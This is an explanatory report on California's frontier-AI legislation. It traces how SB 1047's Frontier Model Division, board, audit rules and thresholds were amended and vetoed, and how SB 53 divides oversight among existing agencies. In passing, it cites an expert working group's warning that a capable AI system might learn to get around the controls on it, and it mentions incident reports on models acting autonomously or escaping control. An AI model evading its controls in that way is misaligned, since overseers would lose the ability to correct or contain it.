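| Who supervises it | The department | Five-member board | Five-member board |
| Its guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Auditors | Division accredits them; developers may use them | From 2028, developers need a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2028, developers need an audit every year; no accreditation |
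| Computing threshold | Set in the bill | Division resets it from 2027 | Division resets it from 2027 |

The analysis describes accrediting auditors and adjusting the computing threshold as new responsibilities for the division, but both were only partly new. The division could already accredit auditors, though developers had not been required to use them. It could also issue guidance on which models the law covered, and now it would issue regulations.

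The committee wanted an adjustable threshold because the right number was uncertain. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, and the European Union had already set its threshold at that level. Models trained with 10²⁶ operations might also be harmless, and the division would then waste time on them. The division would therefore have to update the figure by January 1, 2027 and every year thereafter, taking into account the scientific literature, accepted standards and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If it missed the first deadline, the original figure would stay in force.

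The division could not change the $100 million cost requirement, so in practice it would mostly have been able to raise the computing threshold and exempt models. Lowering the threshold would have added only models that still cost more than $100 million to train, and computing usually gets cheaper. The committee acknowledged that if the cost of 10²⁶ operations fell below that amount, dangerous models could escape the law until the Legislature changed it.

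It would have had more freedom over fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for its safety. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for others' changes to its model. The committee doubted this was workable. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, but OpenAI's instructions indicated that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

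By lowering the fine-tuning threshold, the division could have made companies responsible for the models they modified. No minimum cost applied to fine-tuning, so a low enough threshold would have covered much smaller companies. This weakened the committee's assurance that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, and supported Hyperdimensional's objection. The final bill, as enrolled by the California Legislature, set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

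### The first Board of Frontier Models

The privacy committee created the board because the two changes to the division's powers would, in its view, let the division decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The attorney general would still bring any court case, but the division would have influenced enforcement by setting the accreditation standards for auditors, which affected how hard it was to pass an audit. The committee wanted a board with varied perspectives to keep this work transparent, accountable and fair.

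The board would have had five members from January 2026. The governor would have appointed three, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one member of any background. The governor could also have appointed the board's executive officer, with the Senate's approval, and dismissed that person at will.

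The bill set no terms of office or conflict-of-interest rules for the board, although it reserved a seat for the industry that the division would regulate. Wiener promised the committee that he would keep working on the board's structure. The final bill replaced the original design with the nine-member board.

The same amendments moved the division out of the Department of Technology and into GovOps, the larger agency to which the department belongs. The division had gained some control over who had to comply with the law, but the amendments took away much of its control over what developers had to do. The committee did not mention this loss when it explained the need for a board. Developers no longer had to implement the division's guidance, only to consider it along with advice from the federal standards institute and similar bodies. The division could also no longer add to the information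 that developers had to include in their annual certifications.

### What a developer would have filed

An example shows the division's role under the July 3 version of the bill. Suppose that in 2028 a developer plans to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $150 million of computing power, and that the division has left the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Before training begins, the company must write a safety and security protocol and send the division a copy. The protocol must describe tests that would give reasonable assurance that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It must include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests and explain when the company would shut the model down. The company can start training once its safeguards are in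 place, without waiting for the division to respond. If it later changes the protocol, it has ten business days to send the new version.

Before release, the company must assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It may not release a model that still poses an unreasonable risk. But the company makes this judgment itself and files nothing before release. Its first certification is due within 30 days afterward.

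From then on, the company must certify its compliance every year for as long as the model remains available. The chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign the certification under penalty of perjury. The certification describes the harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol will fail to prevent them, and the steps the officer took to check that the company had complied. The company also attaches its latest audit report. If someone steals the model's weights, or the model acts on its own in a way that increases the risk of critical harm, the company must report it within 72 hours.

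The division could publish a summary of what it learned from the certifications, release the incident report without the company's name, and use this information to revise its guidance. Data center operators had to keep records for seven years on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and the division could ask for those records. They might have revealed a developer that had trained such a model without filing anything.

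The division could not fine the company, inspect its offices, order changes to the protocol or block the release. If it suspected a violation, it could advise the attorney general, who could sue. The bill capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, which for this model would have been $15 million and $45 million. The attorney general could seek these penalties even if the model had harmed no one. A court could order the company to modify, shut down or delete the model only if it had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

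The division's advice had also lost some force since February. The original bill required the attorney general to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking the law, but by July the attorney general could choose whether to sue.

### Whether the bill created a licensing system

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that SB 1047 created "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." The denial was true of the original bill, which did not require an official to approve any model. A developer that could not make a positive safety determination had to refrain from training the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but the developer decided whether such a risk remained.

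Critics had reason to find even this system restrictive. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22 because developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, but had to train it to test it. The chamber overstated the problem when it said this would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether, since a developer could still train a model under the bill's safeguards without making the early determination. The committee nevertheless removed both that determination and the ban on training.

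But in the same document as its denial, the committee added a requirement much closer to a license. From January 1, 2028, a developer could not use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the division.

Unlike a license, the certificate would have come from a private auditor, and the division could not have refused permission for a particular model. But the division would have decided who qualified as an auditor, and accreditation would have expired after three years unless the division extended it. The bill set no deadline for accrediting the first auditors. If none had been accredited by 2028, developers would have had no legal way to release a new covered model. The division would therefore have controlled access to the market indirectly, which comes close to licensing as Anderljung and colleagues described it.

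The requirement lasted 13 days, until the Legislature's July 3 text deleted both the certificate and the accreditation program. Developers would instead hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the division would only issue guidance on how to conduct a good audit. Auditors would record any violations in a report that went to the division with the company's next certification. Those findings could help the attorney general build a case, but they would not stop the company from releasing a model.

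After July 3, the criticism that the bill required licensing was no longer accurate. A developer still could not lawfully release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not need anyone's permission to release one it judged safe. Deleting accreditation also removed half of the committee's original reason for creating a board. The bill kept the board, which would supervise a division whose main remaining power over developers was to reset the thresholds.

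## How the Frontier Model Division was cut in August 2024 and what replaced it

In July 2024, the last committee SB 1047 had to pass before an Assembly floor vote was Appropriations, chaired by Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat. The committee approved the bill on August 15 with amendments from Wiener that removed the Frontier Model Division and gave parts of its work to GovOps, the attorney general and a larger Board of Frontier Models. The changes partly won over Anthropic, the developer that had objected to the division most directly. Most other opponents had objected to different parts of the bill and stayed opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

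### Anthropic's case against the division

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told Wicks that it would support SB 1047 only if the Legislature changed it substantially. The company agreed with the bill's central idea that developers of frontier models should have a written safety protocol, and it doubted that companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own. But its leaders had spent months drafting its own similar plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company concluded that best practices were a matter for research and that a state agency could easily prescribe the wrong ones.

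Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement," or legal action against a developer for breaking safety rules before any harm has happened. Under the bill's July text, the attorney general could seek large penalties from a company whose protocol did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. The company also had to consider guidance that no agency had yet written. Anthropic argued that the state needed the Frontier Model Division only to define the standards it planned to enforce before harm occurred, and that the division would be unnecessary if the Legislature narrowed pre-harm enforcement.

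Anthropic also objected to the division itself. It said the division and the bill's enforcers had a "broad yet vague" mandate in a field without established best practices, and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. It added that many people reasonably worried that the division, with its wide latitude, might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies, depending on its "opinions or political agenda."

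The complaint about latitude was partly out of date by July, because the division's guidance was no longer binding. But the division could still have had some influence in court, since its model jury instructions were to cover how jurors should treat its regulations. The complaint about inexperience was fair, but it would apply to any new agency, and hiring could address it. It applied equally to GovOps, which Anthropic proposed should take over one of the division's tasks.

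Anthropic proposed replacing the division with a system based on deterrence. A company would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could act before a catastrophe only if the company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. GovOps's only power would be to raise the thresholds for covered models after taking public comments, so it could only reduce the number of models under the law.

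Anthropic thought this system would appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore the risk "at their own peril." But the public would share that peril, which is the usual reason for enforcing safety rules before an accident. Deterrence also works only if a company expects to survive the catastrophe and pay for it.

### What other opponents objected to

Few other critics gave the division as much attention. An exception was a letter that Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, published on August 8. Its signatories objected to the division's "broad latitude" to decide from 2027 which models the law covered. They expected start-ups, researchers and universities to pass the original computing threshold soon. They wanted the division to have clear instructions to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with academics, civil society,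 businesses and open-source developers. The July text already required yearly updates and input from most of these groups. The signatories did not ask the Legislature to abolish the division.

In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, a coalition objected first to a duty in the early versions of the bill. The coalition read this duty as requiring developers to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. Its secondary complaints were about the fees that would fund the division and the cost of following guidance from several sources.

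The trade associations focused on developers' duties and the state's role. In March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) opposed the safety determination before training and, like the industry letter of May, preferred federal action. The California State Assembly committee's analysis also listed TechNet, an association of technology companies, among the opponents. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* mainly criticized the perjury penalty for false certifications, which could bring up to four years in prison. It mentioned the division only as the office that would receive the certifications.

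Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, questioned the bill's thresholds. It asked whether expenses such as researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs counted toward the $100 million training cost, and warned that growing computing power would bring many start-ups' models under the bill. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on a CalChamber website, repeated these points but did not discuss the division. Encina concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state, mainly because of uncertainty about liability. However, it gave figures only for the industry's size, not for how many companies the bill would drive away, and acknowledged that the loss was hard to quantify.

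Meta was mainly concerned about open models. Its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google objected more broadly, telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported. It also quoted a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who feared that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech."

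The complaints about missing standards and vague language were arguably reasons to have a division, since it would have issued guidance on how developers could comply with the law. This would not have reassured companies that did not trust the state to write good standards, but removing the division did not make the bill's terms any clearer.

Members of Congress from California also focused on the effects on industry. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned Wiener in an August 7 letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. She cited Meta, which had recently kept some advanced systems out of Europe because of European rules. On August 15, the day the Appropriations Committee acted, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

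### The amendments of August 15

Nathan Calvin explained the cut in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead." Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. By Calvin's account, GovOps took over the division's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors.

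Wiener argued that removing the division would simplify the bill without greatly weakening the state's power to hold bad actors accountable, because enforcement had always belonged to the attorney general. He was right about lawsuits, which the division could never have brought. But without the division, the attorney general's office would have needed its own AI experts to read the companies' filings and spot possible violations.

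CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the text that the Assembly adopted on August 19, with the deletions marked, and shows what happened to the rest of the division's duties. The table compares the July text with the final version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Division's power in July | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reset the computing thresholds | Moved to GovOps, with the board's approval |
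| Issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks | Moved to GovOps, with the board's approval |
| Issue guidance for auditors | Moved to GovOps and became binding regulations, with the board's approval |
| Receive yearly certifications | Became "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, without the perjury penalty |
| Receive safety protocols and audit reports | Developers publish redacted copies and send them to the attorney general |
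| Receive incident reports | Moved to the attorney general, with the same 72-hour deadline |
| Publish summaries of certifications and anonymous incident reports | Dropped |
| Advise the attorney general on violations | Dropped |
| Issue guidance on AI emergencies and appoint a committee to advise the governor on them | Dropped |
| Appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI | Dropped |
| Draft model jury instructions | Dropped, but the bill listed similar factors for courts to consider |
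| Charge developers fees | Dropped |

The version of the bill that the Legislature sent to Newsom does not include the division, although some online trackers of AI laws still describe the final bill as creating it. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) correctly dates the division's removal to August 15. The confusion is understandable because the Board of Frontier Models, which had a similar name, stayed in the bill.

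Without the fees, GovOps had no dedicated funding for its new tasks. It would have needed staff who understood frontier models well enough to reset a computing threshold and write rules for auditors, and the state budget would have had to pay for them. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division to address concerns about overhead, but much of its most technical work still had to be done.

### Weaker penalties, stronger audits and more publication

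The same amendments also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, which mattered more to developers than the removal of the division. After August 15, the bill let the attorney general seek its main penalties only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company would no longer have risked those penalties just for failing to write a protocol.

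The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. Calvin noted that California law already reserved such orders for wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury, so they would be hard to get. The bill also now required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases and is judged by what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.

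Courts would have considered several factors when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and whether the protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers. Much of this came from the list that the division was to use in its jury instructions. Writing these factors into the bill made the standard more predictable, but only another law could have updated it.

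The amendments gave the state more power over auditors. GovOps would have issued binding rules to ensure that audits were independent and effective, and auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke them could have faced civil penalties. The amendments also moved the first yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026. GovOps's rules were not due until January 1, 2027, so the first audits might have followed only general best practices.

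The July version of the bill would have required developers to file their full protocols and audit reports with the division, which had no duty to publish them. The final version would have required developers to publish both, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. The attorney general could have demanded the full versions. Anthropic had suggested publishing protocols instead of filing them with the division.

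But the public would have learned less about incidents, because the attorney general did not inherit the division's duty to publish anonymous reports. If thieves had stolen a model's weights, other companies might never have heard about it.

### The nine-member board

The Board of Frontier Models outlasted the division it was created to supervise, and the August amendments raised its membership from five to nine. According to Calvin, the purpose was to add expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. In the final text, the governor's five appointees were to be:

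- a member of the open-source community
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The speaker's two appointees had to be academics with expertise in AI, while the Senate Rules Committee could choose anyone for its two seats. The August 19 text had removed the only seat reserved for an academic, but legislators brought academics back before the final vote. They also added conflict-of-interest rules, which the first board lacked, and limited members to eight consecutive years.

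The ban on financial interests in regulated companies would have made the industry seat difficult to fill, because the people with the most experience building frontier models were the most likely to have such interests. The governor would probably have had to choose someone from a smaller AI company, or someone willing to sell their shares in the leading developers.

The final text also changed the board's role. The board could not direct GovOps or write rules itself, but it had to approve any regulation or guidance under the law before it could take effect. If the board rejected every new computing threshold GovOps proposed, the original threshold would have stayed in force. If the two never agreed on auditing rules, companies would still have needed yearly audits, but no binding state rules would have governed those audits.

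This arrangement did little to address Anthropic's concern that an agency might follow a political agenda. Two bodies would have had to agree on each rule, but a governor could have influenced both. The governor appoints the secretary who runs GovOps, and would also have chosen a majority of the board and been able to dismiss those members at will. However, GovOps would have had less room to invent standards than the division, because its guidance and auditing rules had to be consistent with those of the federal standards institute and the US AI Safety Institute.

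### Anthropic's qualified support

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but that it was not certain of this. It described the bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. He had kept the rule that data centers must identify large customers and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. In July, Anthropic had promised its support only if the Legislature made all the changes it requested, so it was not committed to endorsing this compromise.

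Anthropic was still worried about GovOps. The agency could issue only nonbinding guidance on safety protocols, but it would also set the rules for mandatory audits. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had met every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care. If GovOps advised developers to run a particular test and a company chose not to, an auditor might treat that choice as a failure of reasonable care and record it in the audit report. The report would go to the attorney general and, in redacted form, to the public. The company would not have had to accept the auditor's recommendations, but ignoring them could have harmed it. Anthropic thought the system would probably not work this way, but found the text ambiguous enough to cause concern.

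The company was open to strict regulation in principle. It told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established best practices, and compared them to the rules for aircraft and cars. Its objection to the division was therefore partly about timing. A legislature that accepted this argument would still have had to decide when to start building an agency, which would need time to hire experts before it could write such rules.

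### Opponents who did not change their position

Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of the changes might help the bill pass. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and called the changes "more about optics than substance." He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. Both comments appear in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Shortly before the amendments, a Meta policy manager told the newspaper that the bill was "really hard" to fix by editing.

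On the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener it opposed the bill. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competition with China. It also objected that the bill gave security responsibilities to the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models. It warned that if states competed with federal agencies for the few available experts, neither would have enough expertise.

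This was one of the better arguments against a state regulator, and it applied as much to GovOps and the board as to the division. But it depended on federal agencies having the necessary powers. OpenAI pointed to the US AI Safety Institute and endorsed a Senate bill to give it formal congressional backing, but the bill would not have made the institute a licensing agency like the one Altman had proposed in 2023. Anthropic agreed that federal action might be best in theory, but told Newsom it did not expect Congress to act in time.

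Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight House members who had asked for a veto, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly on August 19. They welcomed the new duty to publish safety documents and supported the bill's whistleblower protections. But they argued that the tests and standards needed to carry out the law were too undeveloped, and that restrictions on open models would fail because people in other states could still release them. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulatory process. They did not mention the division or its removal.

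The trade groups rejected further compromise. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition sent to legislators on August 23, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said amendments could not fix it. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, acknowledged that the amendments were in good faith but still called for a veto because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Removing an agency could not satisfy that objection, which applied to any law aimed at developers.

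The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called the bill the best "light-touch bill we are ever going to get." He thought some of the August changes clearly improved it and others were concessions that made it less effective.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by a vote of 48–16, according to the official record in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Other sources gave different counts. Fortune (2024) reported 41–9, Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reported 45–15, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* reported 49–15. Fortune's count may date from before all the members had voted, since it has exactly the 41 votes needed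 to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the bill history published by FastDemocracy (2024). Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, when it still contained the division and allowed penalties even when no harm had occurred. Opposition had grown although the bill had become weaker. The reason is not clear from the vote count, but OpenAI, members of Congress and many start-up founders had publicly campaigned against the bill between the two votes.

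### Newsom's veto

In a message to the Senate on September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that its strict standards would have applied to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

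Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in his summary of the bill, as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models." That overstated its role, since its main power was to approve rules and guidance. He did not criticize the board, GovOps or the attorney general's powers, or object to the cost of oversight, but he did not endorse a dedicated regulator either. The veto is therefore poor evidence for or against a new agency, especially as Wiener had removed the division six weeks earlier.

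In parts of the message, Newsom was sympathetic to Wiener's aims. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors," and rejected the claim that a state had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

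Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. Under the bill, GovOps would have revised the computing threshold every year, but no agency could have lowered the minimum training and fine-tuning costs to cover a cheap but dangerous model. Wiener had added these minimums to reassure start-ups and open-source developers, and they left the bill more open to Newsom's criticism.

CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked Newsom for the veto in a statement from CalChamber (2024) and expected more work on AI standards in 2025. Legislators did not override the veto. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds majority needed there for an override. Newsom also announced on the day of the veto that his administration had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill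 opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, which had no Frontier Model Division or board.

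## SB 53 and the use of existing bodies in California

SB 53 divides oversight of frontier developers among existing California agencies, none of which can write binding safety rules. Wiener wrote this bill too, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### The working group's report

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom enlisted experts who formed a working group on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the report at length and explains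 how Wiener used it.

The report mainly recommended transparency. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have access to that knowledge. The report cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group also wanted oversight of models that companies test or use internally, since a capable system might learn to get around the controls on it.

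Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government, while users of their models could do so voluntarily. The group also suggested protecting employees who report dangers in good faith, even if their employer has not broken a law. For example, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have done nothing illegal. The group also emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety work.

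The report said less about institutions. It recommended that the state be able to update its thresholds and, if necessary, replace computing power with another measure. Its example was the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider other evidence and has a scientific panel that can flag risky models below the threshold. But the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) points out that most of the recommendations concerned companies and did not address the government's own need for expertise. California could therefore adopt most of the report without deciding who would have the skills to read the companies' filings.

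SB 53 closely follows the group's advice on transparency and incident reports, but departs from it by placing its main duties on companies with high revenue. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build influential and risky models. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

### What each body does

| Body | Role under SB 53 | Main limit |
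|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Cannot require a developer to change its safety plan |
| Attorney general | Sues large developers for penalties and receives whistleblowers' reports | Cannot set safety standards or change who is covered |
| Department of Technology | Recommends updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027 | Cannot make the updates itself |
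| GovOps | Hosts a group that plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Does not oversee developers |

A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but OES is required to review only the developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others. A large developer must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

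OES can share incident reports with the governor, the Legislature and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual public summary that combines incidents and omits the companies' names.

OES's one rulemaking power is to adopt regulations that recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to SB 53, if the federal requirements are at least as strict and deal with catastrophic risk. This power might spare developers from reporting twice, but OES cannot use it to impose new safety duties.

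The attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, does not report an incident, or breaks its own safety plan. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights from theft. But the committee's analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could probably comply with a weak plan if the plan described its approach to every topic and the company followed it. The attorney general can also act against false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

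Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

### The cuts between July and September 2025

The July version of SB 53 did not create a new agency either, but it gave the attorney general more discretion. From 2027, the attorney general could have changed the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. This power was narrow. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to consult companies, academics and open-source developers, and to favor definitions that a company could apply before it started training a model. The regulations could not have extended the law to developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier. If such companies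 began to pose a catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to propose a new law.

That committee added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety plan, then sent the attorney general a short summary, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

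Amendments of September 5 removed both the audits and the power to change the definition. The other changes mostly weakened the bill too.

| Feature | July | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Where incident reports go | Attorney general | OES |
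| Revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Developers publish them | Developers send confidential summaries to OES |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
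| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Covers only employees who work on safety risks |

Some changes went against the companies. The threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the bill placed new, lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), criticized the late changes to who counts as a protected employee. Outside testers, who may be the first to find a dangerous capability, lost the bill's protection because they are usually contractors.

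In 2024, Wiener's allies said the Frontier Model Division was removed to reduce institutional overhead. That explains the 2025 cuts less well, because the attorney general's office already existed and writing an occasional regulation would have added little to its costs. Legislators still took away the office's discretion over who had to comply. Dropping the audits also left the state without a regular independent check on whether companies followed their plans.

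### Costs and a separate bill for AI expertise

In its August 20 analysis of the July version of SB 53, the appropriations committee reported that the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would have paid for outside consultants and eight posts for lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. The department told the committee it could not do the work without additional funding.

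These figures do not apply to the law that Newsom signed. Under the July version, the Department of Justice would have received the incident reports and summaries of the audits. The September amendments moved the incident reports to OES, whose costs the August analysis had no reason to estimate. The amendments did not make the reports any easier to understand, and OES is an emergency agency whose duties range from earthquakes to wildfires.

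The state's general budget also covered the costs of SB 53, because the bill charged developers no fees. GovOps expected to spend another $2.5 million planning CalCompute, more than the yearly cost of enforcing the safety provisions.

At the same hearing, the committee considered SB 69, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney to build AI expertise in the Department of Justice. The bill would have required the department to designate a team or office for legal and policy questions about AI, recruit or train technical staff, and work with universities and civil rights groups. The department expected to need 28 posts, costing $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year afterward. The later figure equals $250,000 a post, including consultants, the same as for SB 53.

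SB 69 was much broader than SB 53. Its staff would have worked on criminal law and public rights as well as AI companies, so the 28 posts are not an estimate of how many people it takes to oversee frontier developers. But the bill directly addressed the shortage of expertise that the working group had largely passed over, and the Assembly's two policy committees approved it 14–0 and 12–0. It is unclear whether the department ever received those posts. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, after the 2025 session, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

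### Supporters and opponents

In early votes on SB 53, the Senate approved the original version 37–0, and the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees approved later versions 12–0 and 10–0. Opinion outside the Legislature was still divided.

| Position in September 2025 | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Support | More than 50, including Anthropic, labor unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and AI safety groups |
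| Oppose unless amended | CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two national technology trade groups and a Los Angeles business federation |

The privacy committee published these positions and listed no neutral parties. Anthropic was the only leading developer on its lists. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all criticized SB 1047, did not appear by name, although trade associations may have represented their views. The committee also cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the previous week's amendments.

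CalChamber had softened its position since 2024, when it told legislators that no amendment could fix SB 1047. A year later, in a joint letter with TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more. The three groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and more time to investigate incidents. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and thought California's existing whistleblower laws were sufficient.

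One objection in their letter would have made the law broader. They argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and quoted the working group's warning about small companies. To focus on risk, legislators would have needed a way to identify risky models without relying on revenue, which is hard without giving some official more discretion.

The groups raised few objections to the state bodies themselves. But they worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries from OES, and they considered quarterly reports unnecessary.

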